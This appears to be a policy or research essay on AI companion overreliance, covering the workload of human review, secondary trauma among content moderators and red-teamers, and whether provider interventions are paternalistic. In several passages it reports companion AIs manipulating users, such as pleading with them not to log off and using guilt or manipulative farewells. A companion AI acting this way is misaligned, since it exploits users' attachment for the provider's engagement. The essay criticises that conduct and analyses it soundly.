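- At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 300,000 hours.
- At 40 hours a week, that is work for 7,500 full-time reviewers.

Real software would also flag the wrong people. The earlier detector, with 90% recall and 12% precision, would produce 13.6 million flags a week, which would take about 57,000 people to review. These reviewers would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of some 12 million users flagged by mistake.

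These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Dependence develops slowly, so a provider could review each person once a quarter instead of every week. If the software kept flagging the same people, that would reduce the number of reviewers from 57,000 to about 4,400, which a large company could hire. But a reviewer reading at an ordinary pace gets through only about 2,400 words in ten minutes. Transcripts as long as Brooks's would take around 70 hours to read, and a pattern of dependence may only be visible over months of messages.

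Limiting review to users in danger would not reduce the workload enough either. OpenAI separately estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which happens to be the same share as for attachment. Even a perfect detector would therefore again create work for 7,500 reviewers, and these reviews would be urgent. The trusted-contact feature avoids the problem because staff review only the chats of people who have enrolled. If 1% of users had enrolled, a perfect detector would create work for 75 reviewers, and the imperfect one for about 570.

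### What to reserve people for

Human reviewers' time is scarce, so there is a good case for reserving it for acute danger, appeals and audits, and letting software handle dependence that develops slowly. In an emergency, the next step may be to tell a friend or call the police, which the provider can't undo, so a few minutes of human judgement can prevent a great deal of harm. In an appeal, someone has already suffered from a decision and is asking for another look. A few auditors can find errors that affect millions of people. When dependence develops slowly, the software has time to ask more than once, and a mistaken question does the user little harm. Leaving these cases to software also protects users' privacy and spares staff some of the distress of reading them.

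This division of labour leaves software in charge of the cases it is worst at assessing. A statement about wanting to die tonight is comparatively easy to detect, but it is much harder to tell whether a widower's friends drifted away or he dropped them. The detectors tested by Nguyen and colleagues failed at the two behaviours closest to compulsive and exclusive reliance. If people are better than software at understanding a life, it seems perverse to give them the cases that least require that understanding.

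The objection is weaker because reviewers read the same messages as the software, so they have no better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues' annotators agreed least about compulsive return, and the variation between hotline centres suggests that professionals differ even when they know more. Only the widower knows why he stays at home, and software can ask him as easily as a reviewer can.

That reply works only while the software sticks to steps that do little harm if it is wrong, such as questions and offers. It doesn't cover a user who says everything is fine when it isn't. It also doesn't justify letting software impose a limit that the user has refused, because a mistake then does the user much more harm. Before taking a step like that, the provider should have a trained person read the relevant conversations and talk to the user, if the user is willing.

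Users should also be able to ask to talk to a person. Another automatic reminder may not help a student who has failed for weeks to log off at midnight, but a short conversation with someone who has helped others in her position might get her to try something new. Because she would make the request, no one would have to search for her, and she could decide how much of her chat history to share.

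## What reviewing distressing conversations does to the reviewers

If a provider reserves human review for users in danger, its reviewers will spend their days reading the most distressing conversations its software can find. They may develop secondary trauma, which is trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. Nobody seems to have published a study of people who review companion chats, so any estimate of the harm must be inferred from other jobs.

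The closest well-studied job is commercial content moderation. Moderators look at posts, images and videos that users or software have flagged and decide whether they break a platform's rules. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide.

### How distressed content moderators are

Ruth Spence and her colleagues at Middlesex University ran two of the main surveys of content moderators. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024) surveyed moderators recruited through professional networks and social media. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed moderators at a single company in the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 took part. Both surveys used the CORE-10, ten questions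 about psychological distress over the past week, each scored from 0 to 4.

In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 134 current and former moderators in Africa the same questions and interviewed 15 of them. Nearly all of the 134 had worked on content from Meta or TikTok. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used separate questionnaires for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also interviewed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and compared them with 26 people there who labelled data or provided technical support.

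| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 online volunteers | 34.6% had at least moderate distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators at one company, mostly in Asia | 24.4% had at least moderate distress |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 moderators in Africa, 83 of whom had left the job | 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
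| Gauthier and colleagues, international sample | 166 moderators | 48.5% had probable depression and 25.9% probable PTSD, by questionnaire |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US sample | 19 moderators | 42.1% had probable depression and 26.3% probable PTSD, by questionnaire; 5.3% had PTSD, by interview |

The African moderators were worse off than the percentages show, because the 55% leaves out people with moderate distress, whom the Middlesex surveys counted. The 2025 survey's abstract also rounds its 24.4% up to "over a quarter".

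How far these groups are from normal is harder to judge because the papers use different baselines. Moderators at the entertainment company averaged 10.7 on the CORE-10. Spence and DeMarco compare this with a study in which adults averaged 4.7, but Abdelkadir and colleagues use a figure of 9.9, which would make these moderators almost typical. The African moderators averaged 21.9, which is high by either standard.

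Questionnaires also overstate how many people have a diagnosable illness. Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD, but only one met the criteria when assessed by a trained interviewer. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to 26%. The interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and in nobody from the comparison group. Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point, compared with 7 of the 26 people in the comparison group, though some of the moderators' episodes may have come before the job.

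The comparison group, whose work nobody expected to be distressing, also had health problems. On a questionnaire, 31% of them scored as probably depressed, and they drank more heavily than the moderators. Some of the distress in these surveys therefore probably comes from conditions common to many technology jobs, or from the kind of people who take those jobs.

### Whether more exposure means more distress

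In both Middlesex surveys, moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but their figures suggest that distress rises mainly with daily exposure. Daily viewers scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than people who rarely saw such content and 4.5 points higher than people who saw it weekly or monthly, so the last two groups hardly differed.

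Abdelkadir and colleagues found a link of similar size. Each additional point on a seven-point exposure scale was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, or 5.4 points between the lowest and highest exposure, after they adjusted for factors such as platform and time in the job.

Gauthier and colleagues, however, found no significant link between symptoms and the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing material. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, because they compared different things. The Middlesex team compared people who saw distressing content daily with people who hardly ever saw it. Everyone in the international sample, and every moderator in Seattle, did this work for at least six hours a week, most commonly for two or three hours a day. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that employers' limits on exposure left too little variation in hours to reveal an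 effect. All the results would fit if daily exposure does harm but an hour more or less within that range makes little difference, or if the extra hour matters but the samples were too small to show it.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on working conditions and individual responses as well as exposure. Their evidence about working conditions is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Moderators who rated their workplace culture as poor had more severe depression in both samples, but not more severe PTSD. In the US sample, nothing about the job at the start predicted either condition three months later. The strongest predictor was how often moderators had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser", which is unsurprising because such thoughts are a common feature of depression.

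The 2024 Middlesex survey seems to offer better, though not conclusive, evidence that working conditions matter. Exposure was no longer significantly linked to distress once the researchers accounted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers infer that supportive colleagues and feedback soften the effect of exposure. To show that, they would have needed to test whether exposure harmed moderators with support less than those without it, and they didn't. The result could also arise because people in distress withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about resting.

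### Limits of asking people once

Most of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned each person only once, so it can't establish whether the work caused the distress. Someone who is already depressed may find more of what they see distressing, and so report more exposure. None of the studies assessed moderators before they started the job, so they can't rule out that people with earlier trauma were more likely to take it.

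If the worst-affected moderators resign, a survey of current staff will also make the job look safer than it is. In Africa, former moderators scored 3.7 points higher than current ones after adjustment. Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting trauma, and several interviewees described flashbacks and fear of strangers long after they left. But the most distressed moderators may have left first. Unemployment may also play a part, because former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who hadn't. The researchers also recruited through online groups of moderators while some moderators were suing the companies, and people hurt by the job may have been more eager to respond.

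Self-selection is a smaller problem at the entertainment company, where four in five moderators responded. The rate of distress there was lower than in the earlier open online survey, as expected if distressed people volunteer more readily. But the two groups also differed in age, sex and location, so the lower rate is only weak evidence of this bias.

Following reviewers from before their first shift until well after their last would provide better evidence. The questionnaires need work too. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) examined 143 studies that had tested psychological measures in related occupations and found serious gaps in the regions where companies hire many of their reviewers.

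### Colleagues, coping and counselling

Fairly consistent but non-experimental evidence suggests that support from colleagues helps. Moderators with supportive colleagues were less distressed in the 2024 survey, and those in the international sample who felt more connected to other people had milder depression. In the same sample, people who had told fewer others about their job had worse symptoms. Confidentiality agreements may make this isolation worse. One of the African moderators compared these agreements to being beaten and then forbidden to seek help.

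How people cope also matters. At the entertainment company, moderators who dealt with problems directly, by planning and taking steps, were less distressed, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or drinking, were more distressed. But a moderator who feels well may find it easier to make plans. In Seattle, avoidance also predicted worse PTSD and depression symptoms three months later, which is somewhat stronger evidence because coping was measured first. Spence and DeMarco recommend training in problem-solving, but they didn't test any.

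Counselling at work has had mixed results. Moderators who used the entertainment company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was no lower. 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. People who worried about its confidentiality were considerably more distressed than those who didn't.

In Africa, where outsourcing companies employed the moderators, all 15 interviewees found the wellness programmes unhelpful. They said counsellors passed on what they heard to managers. Steiger and colleagues mention press reports of counsellors elsewhere being pressured to do the same. One moderator recalled a therapist who made her imagine a disturbing picture again in detail. Another calculated that the two therapists at a site with more than 200 staff per shift could see at most 42 people a day.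 Some sites held team-building events at weekends and threatened to deduct the cost from the pay of anyone who stayed away. A service like this might well do nothing for distress, or increase it. The contrast suggests that the value of counselling depends on whether staff trust the counsellor and can get an appointment.

### The bulletproof glass exercise

Some guides for journalists advise imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen when viewing traumatic images. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice on 202 people recruited online, only 13 of whom had worked as moderators. Participants judged 32 images, at least half of them graphic, such as a photograph of a dead body. The researchers randomly chose about half the participants to imagine the glass and reminded them three times during the task.

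The glass made almost no difference. In the five minutes after the task, people who had imagined it had an average of 9.4 intrusive thoughts about the images, compared with 9.9 for the others. On a scale from 6 to 24, anxiety rose by about five points in both groups. The thoughts were somewhat less vivid and less unwanted in the glass group, but they weren't significantly less distressing. Participants who believed the glass had helped them became more anxious than those who didn't, perhaps because the people most upset by the images were the most eager to believe in it.

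The exercise seemed plausible but failed a simple test, though one session with volunteers can't show how it would affect a moderator who used it every day for a year. Other quick remedies have done no better. McDonough and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which blurring images or turning them grey didn't reduce harm, though some earlier studies had found that it did. They also cite an experiment in which pictures of baby animals during breaks left experienced moderators more stressed.

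### An employer tests its own programme

The longest study of a protective programme, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), followed moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs for up to 18 months while they attended resilience training. It also has the clearest conflict of interest, because all six authors worked for TaskUs, which employed the moderators and ran the training. They report that they took no part in delivering the sessions and kept individual answers from managers.

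Moderators practised skills such as calming the nervous system in sessions held during paid working time, and attendance was 80% to 90%. Their secondary trauma barely changed, averaging 21.1 on a scale from 10 to 50 in their first months and 21.2 about a year later. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly. There was no comparison group, so we can't know whether the trauma score would have been just as steady without the training. Savio and colleagues nonetheless describe the steady score as a critical finding that underlines the programme's "protective effect".

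Only 131 of the 311 participants provided data at the last stage. The published averages imply that those 131 started with an average trauma score of 20.2, and the other 180 with about 21.8. Some of the 180 had joined too late to reach the last survey, but others may have left because they were struggling. TaskUs had also screened applicants for psychological resilience, so its moderators may have coped better than most to begin with.

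Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators the training for an experiment, but this objection is weak because nobody knows whether the training works. They suggest comparing different programmes instead. A company could also introduce a programme at one site after another in random order, so that everyone gets it eventually and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison.

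### From images to intimate conversations

Gonzalez and Matias define content review as repeatedly classifying potentially harmful material without being able to intervene in the situation that produced it. The material can be text, including suicide notes, so the definition covers much of what a companion provider's reviewers would do, but their work would differ from image moderation in ways that could make it easier or harder to bear.

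The most obvious difference is that companion chats are mostly text. Reading distressing material is probably less shocking than seeing it, but it can still do harm. Gonzalez and Matias cite a review of 15 studies in which 45% of people who worked with refugees and other displaced people had secondary traumatic stress, including intrusive memories of stories they had heard. Emergency dispatchers also work from what people tell them, and Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of such jobs that link indirect exposure to PTSD, depression and substance use, though less strongly than direct danger. Crisis counsellors do work even more like that of companion reviewers. Mishara and Côté found that counsellors lacked empathy in many calls, which could be a sign of exhaustion but could equally reflect poor training or the hotline's routine.

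Companion reviewers would also spend longer on each case. An image moderator often decides within 10 to 30 seconds and may get through a thousand items in a shift. Someone who spends ten minutes on each conversation reviews far fewer but learns much more about each person. In the Seattle study, more empathetic people had more severe depression, although the larger international sample showed no such link. If the link is real, the people best suited to understanding a lonely user may be the ones the work hurts most.

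Content moderators seldom see the same person twice, but someone reviewing companion conversations may see the same distressed user every week. A reviewer who follows one user for months might be glad to see them recover, but might also come to dread seeing their name, or feel to blame if the messages stop. Assigning a new reviewer each time would avoid this, but it would expose the user's secrets to more staff and lose the context that justified human review. A small, fixed team for each returning user would be a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested one.

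Powerlessness may be the hardest part of the work for reviewers. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs. A reviewer who reads that someone plans to die, and can only choose a category from a menu, could easily feel that they failed to prevent it. Problem-focused coping would also be of little use to them, because it depends on being able to do something about the problem. Hotline counsellors can at least talk to the caller and find out whether help arrived.

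However, a reviewer who decides against contacting a relative and later learns that the user died may suffer more than one who had no power to act. This is another reason to copy the hotlines' rule that a supervisor shares the most serious decisions.

### Labelling conversations and playing a part

Companies also pay people to read intimate or disturbing text to train and test AI systems. Abdelkadir and colleagues mention Kenyan moderators who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, through the outsourcing company Sama, to make ChatGPT safer. Little is known about how often such work causes lasting harm, either to these moderators or to people who rate ordinary chats, such as OpenAI's contractors.

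There is more testimony from red-teamers, who test an AI by posing as malicious users and trying to provoke harmful replies. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) collect reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and PTSD symptoms among red-teamers. They argue that taking part in a disturbing conversation affects people differently from reading one, because taking part can change how people see themselves. The reports come mainly from interviews and journalism, so they can't show how common these problems are. Red-teamers in a study by Anthropic, however, felt positive about their tasks.

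Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment that makes the reports more believable. Participants had to give electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she made a mistake. They knew she wasn't real, yet their bodies showed signs of stress. This happened even when she communicated only by text, though the reaction was weaker than when they could see and hear her.

A staff member who took over a conversation and had to speak as the user's companion would be playing a part, as red-teamers do, but with a real person who might be in love with the character. They would have to choose between feigning affection and hurting someone who was already distressed. The deception is bad for the user and probably bad for the staff member too.

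### Working conditions to budget for

A provider that employs reviewers has to take precautions before the evidence is perfect, but it should know which ones have some evidence behind them and which are sensible guesses.

| Condition | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A daily limit on distressing conversations | Three surveys link frequent exposure to distress, but none shows where the limit should be |
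| Rotation to other work | Researchers recommend it, mainly by analogy with other jobs |
| Breaks that don't count against targets | In one survey, people who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed |
| Paid time with colleagues | Surveys link support from colleagues and other people to fewer symptoms |
| News of what happened after a decision | In one survey, people who got feedback on their work were less distressed |
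| Authority to act on what they read | An inference from moral injury and from studies of coping |
| Confidential care from an independent therapist | One survey links worries about confidentiality to distress, and interviewees asked for outside therapists; no trial |
| The same terms for contractors | Interviews in Africa; no study isolates the effect of the contract |

Providers should limit the number of distressing conversations each reviewer reads, as well as the hours. At ten minutes each, a reviewer can read 24 conversations in four hours. If 12% of the conversations the software selects are real cases, about three of those 24 will be, compared with about 14 if the share rises to 57%. The better software would spare many users an unnecessary loss of privacy, but it would also expose the reviewer to nearly five times as many real cases a day. A provider that upgrades its software should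 therefore lower the number of conversations it expects each person to read.

Such limits cost money, because a provider that caps distressing material at 20 hours a week per reviewer needs twice as many reviewers as one that allows 40. Reviewers could spend their remaining hours auditing ordinary conversations or handling appeals that involve no crisis.

Telling reviewers what happened after an intervention is cheaper, but it has to respect users' privacy. If the company contacted a user's sister, it may be enough for the reviewer to learn that she received the message and got in touch with the user. The reviewer doesn't need to know what the user said to her. If even that much feedback isn't possible, the provider could tell the whole team how many people had accepted help that month.

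Good care is also affordable for a small team. If 75 reviewers each had a 50-minute session every two weeks, the sessions would take about 31 hours a week. With time for notes, that is roughly the work of two therapists. The therapists should work for an outside firm and report nothing about individuals to the provider. Care should continue after people leave, since some of the harm may emerge or persist afterward. One former moderator in South Africa had only a Kenyan phone number for support, and she couldn't afford to call it.

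Higher pay alone may not protect moderators from depression. Probable depression affected 42% of the Seattle moderators, most of whom earned at least $90,000 a year, and 48% of the international sample, most of whom earned $30,000 or less. The Seattle group is too small for a firm conclusion, and decent pay matters for other reasons. Several African moderators said they couldn't afford a therapist outside the company, and some had moved to another country for a job advertised as translation or customer service. A provider should tell applicants what they will read and let them withdraw without losing money.

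These protections are harder to deliver when review is outsourced. One TikTok moderator recalled that the client's training always stressed wellness, but the company that employed her allowed little time for it. A provider that uses contractors should write the limits, breaks and care into the contract and pay enough to cover them. It should also talk to the reviewers without their managers present. Another moderator said that when a client's representative visited, a project manager followed him even to the toilet so that nobody could speak to him alone.

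## Consent and paternalism

Even a well-trained and well-treated reviewer can choose an intervention that the user doesn't want. The provider may end a conversation at midnight, allow staff to read the chat, or contact a relative, and a user who is harming nobody else may object. Most adults expect to run their own lives, even when they do it badly. A provider that overrules them for their own good therefore has to show more than that it knows what would help.

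### What makes an intervention paternalistic

According to the definition that Gerald Dworkin gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one person acts paternalistically towards another if three conditions hold:

- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person hasn't consented to it;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will be good for that person.

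A provider that locks a student out of her companion app at midnight to protect her sleep is acting paternalistically if she didn't ask for the lock. If she requested it, the provider isn't acting paternalistically, because she consented. Locking everyone out at midnight to save computing costs isn't paternalistic either, though she loses the same conversation. Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference, so a provider that secretly made a companion duller to loosen a user's attachment would probably be acting paternalistically, even though it forbade nothing.

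The classic case against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought society may advise and persuade adults about conduct that affects only themselves, but may not force them. In his best-known example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children, delirious people and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thinking. A user deep in conversation with a companion AI at four in the morning might fit that description, but probably not for months on end.

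Joel Feinberg later developed these exceptions into a theory. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which means interfering for a person's own good only when their choice is not substantially voluntary. He rejected hard paternalism, which permits interference even when a competent adult has chosen freely. He believed that people's lives belong to them and that they must be free to risk them.

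Arneson considers this rejection too absolute. Some interferences barely limit a person's control over their life and could prevent enormous harm, and he calls it "fanaticism" to rule out even those. If he is right, a provider could show an unwanted message to a user who had chosen freely, provided enough was at stake. His argument gives much less support to withdrawing a companion from a contented adult, because the user would lose a lot and nobody has shown that they would gain.

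Feinberg was mainly concerned with criminal law, and a provider can't imprison its users or stop them from leaving. But users usually can't take the companion with them, so the threat of losing an account can put heavy pressure on someone attached to the companion.

### The argument from voluntariness

Soft paternalism provides the most promising argument for overruling some users:

1. It is permissible to interfere with a harmful choice, for the person's own good, if the choice is not substantially voluntary.
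2. Compulsion and manipulation make choices less voluntary.
3. Some overreliant users act under compulsion or manipulation.
4. It is therefore permissible to interfere with these users' choices for their own good.

Most philosophers accept the opening premise, but voluntariness comes in degrees. Grill (2012) explains in *Paternalism* that it depends on how well informed and calm a person is, how well they reason, and how free they are from manipulation, outside pressure and inner compulsion. Few choices meet all of these conditions fully. Feinberg proposed asking whether a choice is voluntary enough, with a standard that rises as the harm gets larger and harder to reverse. A choice to die would have to meet a very high standard, while a choice to stay up for another hour with a companion needs to meet only a low one, because the user can catch up on sleep. The standard should rise if the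 user has repeated that choice for a year and is losing their job or friends as a result.

Users may not welcome interference even when their choices fall short of the standard. Grill points out that people may reasonably want to deal with their private mistakes themselves, even when they act out of confusion or strong emotion. Someone who impulsively spends a whole Sunday with a companion may regard impulsiveness as part of who they are. A provider still has to show that interfering is likely to do more good than harm.

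Ethicists have long debated how far compulsion in addiction reduces voluntariness. Some have argued that people with a drug addiction can't refuse an offer of drugs, and so can't consent to a trial that supplies them. *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2015) rejects this conclusion, but also calls the reply that addiction isn't compulsion too simple, because addiction can impair autonomy without being irresistible. *The voluntary nature of decision making in addiction* argues that voluntariness fluctuates with a person's cravings and the options they believe they have.

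If compulsive use of a companion is similar, the student may choose quite freely at noon but much less so at three in the morning. A provider should therefore ask her during the day about limits on her use, and it shouldn't treat her as permanently incapable of deciding for herself just because she couldn't stop last night.

Manipulation raises a different problem, because people who give in to it still seem to make a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips and threats to withdraw friendship as common manipulative tactics. It also discusses an objection from the philosopher Sarah Buss, who argues that manipulation doesn't usually take away the target's choice and that people often manipulate each other harmlessly, for example when falling in love. On this view, a user who stays because the companion pleads has still decided to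 stay.

One reply is that people who act on false beliefs or under pressure are less able to achieve what they themselves want. This is convincing when a user has already decided to leave. In the experiment with manipulative farewells, most of the people who kept writing were repeating that they had to go. The reply is less convincing when a user wants to stay simply because the companion is charming.

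Some users are clearly compelled or manipulated. Teenagers have described trying and failing to give up Character.AI, and several people Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt responsible for a companion that kept asking for reassurance. But even a full transcript may not settle whether a companion manipulated someone. When one participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much such an experience meant to her. The remark could have been a first step toward turning her against her parents, or it could have been ordinary sympathy and quite possibly true.

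The conclusion follows, but it applies to fewer people than it may seem to. Overreliance can be exclusive or reduce autonomy without being compulsive, and a person can freely choose either kind. One person may prefer a companion to every person they know, and another may let a companion settle all their quarrels, much as people hire a professional to manage their money. Both may be mistaken, but unless their choices were involuntary for some other reason, a provider that overruled them would need to defend hard paternalism.

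### Why strong attachment isn't compulsion

Many users would say that they stay with a companion because they love it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. One member who felt panic at the thought of losing a companion wrote, "Some might call this emotional dependency (maybe it is), but I don't care." This person has considered the possibility of dependence and accepted it. The panic does not by itself show that the attachment is involuntary, since people who married freely also panic at the thought of losing a husband or wife.

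The objection is right about attachment, but the argument from voluntariness doesn't depend on attachment being compulsive. It applies to people who want to stop but can't. The provider should look for a conflict between what a person does and what they want. Someone who no longer enjoys the conversations may have this conflict, even though someone deeply in love may not.

Expected regret isn't enough to show such a conflict. Arneson gives the example of young people who choose to smoke because it suits their self-image, though they know older smokers tend to regret it. By Feinberg's standard, their choice can still be voluntary. Likewise, a provider can't overrule a 25-year-old just because she will wish at 40 that she had spent more evenings with people.

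A provider cannot infer compulsion from harm alone. Grill argues that if a provider calls a choice involuntary simply because it turned out badly, the provider is imposing its own standards of what is reasonable. For example, it might decide that nobody in their right mind would decline a dinner invitation in order to talk to software, and then treat everyone who does so as incapable of choosing.

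### Whether a provider can judge voluntariness

A provider usually has only the user's messages and pattern of use, which rarely show whether the user knows the risks, has tried to cut down, or would make the same choice after a good night's sleep. Nguyen and colleagues say that conversations don't reveal a person's underlying psychological state. If the provider can't identify involuntary choices, permission to interfere with them may seem useless.

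Soft paternalism offers a partial answer. Most people who accept it would allow a brief interference when someone seems about to harm themselves, to find out whether the person knows what they are doing and means to do it. A provider could, for example, tell the student that she has been online past 3 a.m. on five nights this week and ask whether that is what she wants. Her answer is better evidence than anything the provider could infer from her earlier messages.

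A provider that asks a user whether he is happy with his evenings has to accept the answer. If he says yes and it keeps asking until he says no, it is no longer trying to find out. If it treats denial as a symptom, no user could ever show that their choice was voluntary. Accepting the answer does mean that the provider will miss some people who are in trouble but say they are fine. It can leave the offer of help open and ask again after a few months or a clear change.

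If a user may be about to die, a provider may act on weaker evidence that the user is not choosing freely, because a mistake about this would be irreversible. Hotlines do the same when they send help to a caller who refuses it.

### A guardian that profits from the attachment

Grill thinks the strongest defence of a general rule against paternalism is practical, because people who interfere with others to benefit them are often selfish, corrupt or incompetent, especially inside institutions. This concern applies to companion providers, which earn money from attachment and have little experience of treating it. Some users already distrust them. Of the Reddit posts, 2.3% mentioned emotional manipulation by companies, and one member wondered whether companions would become unaffordable or start including advertisements in their replies.

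A provider with a financial conflict of interest should face limits on what it may decide by itself. It can still offer a time limit or ask a question, because the user is free to refuse, but it shouldn't be the only judge of whether a user is fit to make a choice. Requiring it to leave everyone alone wouldn't solve the problem, because that is often what its financial interest favours too.

Mill thought adults should be free to drink, but he called alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justified the state in restricting the sellers and demanding guarantees from them. By the same reasoning, a provider's profit from users' attachment is a better reason for outsiders to control the provider than for the provider to control its users.

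### Correcting a wrong

Some interventions need none of this justification. Suppose a companion has been begging users not to log off, and the provider retrains it to say goodbye. This isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition, and the provider doesn't need users' consent. The change doesn't interfere with their liberty, since they can leave more easily and are still free to stay. The provider also has a reason for the change other than users' welfare, because it has been pressuring them for its own benefit and ought to stop.

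Even if the provider never intended the begging, it controls the model and profits from the extra time. Once the provider knows about the begging, it is responsible for letting it continue.

Some changes to a companion don't correct a wrong. Someone who writes a scene with a jealous vampire has asked for the jealousy, and playing on people's emotions may not be wrong in drama. Warmth isn't manipulation either, so a provider that makes every companion colder because users are too fond of them is interfering with something users value, and is open to the charge of paternalism even if it calls the change a correction.

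The provider also has to correct itself openly. Mill argued that someone who encourages another person to rely on them, and to build part of their life on that expectation, takes on new moral obligations, which can be overridden but not ignored. He had marriage and other agreements in mind, but the point also applies to a company that sells a lasting relationship. The company can stop the companion's begging without users' permission, but should tell them what is changing so that they don't think their companion has lost interest in them.

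A provider shouldn't manipulate users out of an unhealthy attachment, even with good intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Even if the friend is justified, it would have been better to help her without manipulation. A provider can nearly always do that, for instance by asking a question or offering a usage limit. It shouldn't train the companion to make users feel guilty about neglecting their friends.

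### Consent to being monitored

A provider has to look for worrying patterns before it can ask users about them. Agreeing to the terms of service is poor evidence of consent to this monitoring, since few people read them. A widower who read a clause about "safety monitoring" also wouldn't learn from it that software is estimating how much he depends on his companion. In the Reddit community, 0.9% of posts raised privacy concerns. This could mean that members don't mind being watched or, equally, that they don't know what the company does with their conversations.

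Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring could become surveillance if a provider keeps the results as lasting profiles or uses them to increase engagement. A list of the most attached users would also identify the people most likely to pay. Users should therefore be able to agree to monitoring for their safety without agreeing to any commercial use of the results, and the provider should delete the results when it no longer needs them. Users also can't consent on behalf of the partners, relatives and friends whose secrets they share with companions, which is another reason to store as little as possible.

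Data protection law may require providers to get users' consent before checking them for unhealthy attachment. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a special legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process information that reveals someone's mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers sensitive information that a company could infer from ordinary data. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, expressly covers health information that companies infer with algorithms.

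An estimate that a user is depressed or suicidal would almost certainly count as health data. It is less clear whether an estimate of emotional reliance would, because relying on a companion isn't an illness. But a provider that uses this estimate to find people whose attachment is harming them would have difficulty arguing that the estimate is unrelated to their health.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. A user who must accept monitoring or lose a beloved companion may not be choosing freely. The regulation allows an exception to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which someone typing messages usually isn't. A provider that wants to scan every conversation for suicide risk may therefore need another legal ground.

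The best policy is probably for the provider to check all users for signs of acute danger, where the law allows it, and tell them so plainly, but to check for signs of dependence only with each user's consent. Some of the most dependent users would refuse, and the provider would miss them. These users could still set limits or ask for help, and they would know that no one was measuring their attachment when they talked to their companion.

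### Consent to being interrupted

A provider hardly needs users' permission to ask a short question once, because it takes so little from them, but it needs a better reason to keep asking. Mill thought that the state could require warning labels on poison, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is dangerous. But a user who has seen 20 reminders that the companion is software can reasonably wish not to see another. The provider should let adults turn off repeated notices about dependence, unless the law requires them. It should also let adults choose the times when they would least mind an interruption.

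A Fudan University report proposes "protective friction" for AI companions, as part of an approach to governance based on users' vulnerability. Friction can protect people without taking a decision away from them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when users keep deferring to their companion, the companion could ask what they think before giving its own view, or offer several possibilities instead of one answer. A user who finds this irritating should be able to say so and get a direct reply.

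A cap on the hours every adult can spend with a companion AI is harder to defend. Mill opposed reducing temptation by limiting the number of beer-houses, since this would inconvenience everyone because of those who drank too much. He thought such a limit fit only for a society that treated its workers like children. A cap on hours would similarly restrict many contented users to help a minority with unhealthy attachments.

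### Consent to others being told

Contacting a user's friend or relative requires more specific consent than asking the user a question. The user should know who will hear from the provider, what would trigger the message and what it would contain. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature meets most of these conditions for suicide risk, and a companion app could offer something similar for dependence. The student might ask the app to message her flatmate if she is still online at two in the morning three nights in a row. She could remove the flatmate if the messages led to arguments.

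Consent to contact relatives matters because a provider doesn't know how they will react. One member of the Reddit community told people close to them about their companion and felt judged and rejected instead of supported. Another used a companion to keep from suicide and self-harm. The last time this person had opened up to people, those people left, and the person then attempted suicide. If a provider messaged the family about an unhealthy attachment, someone like this could lose the support they still have.

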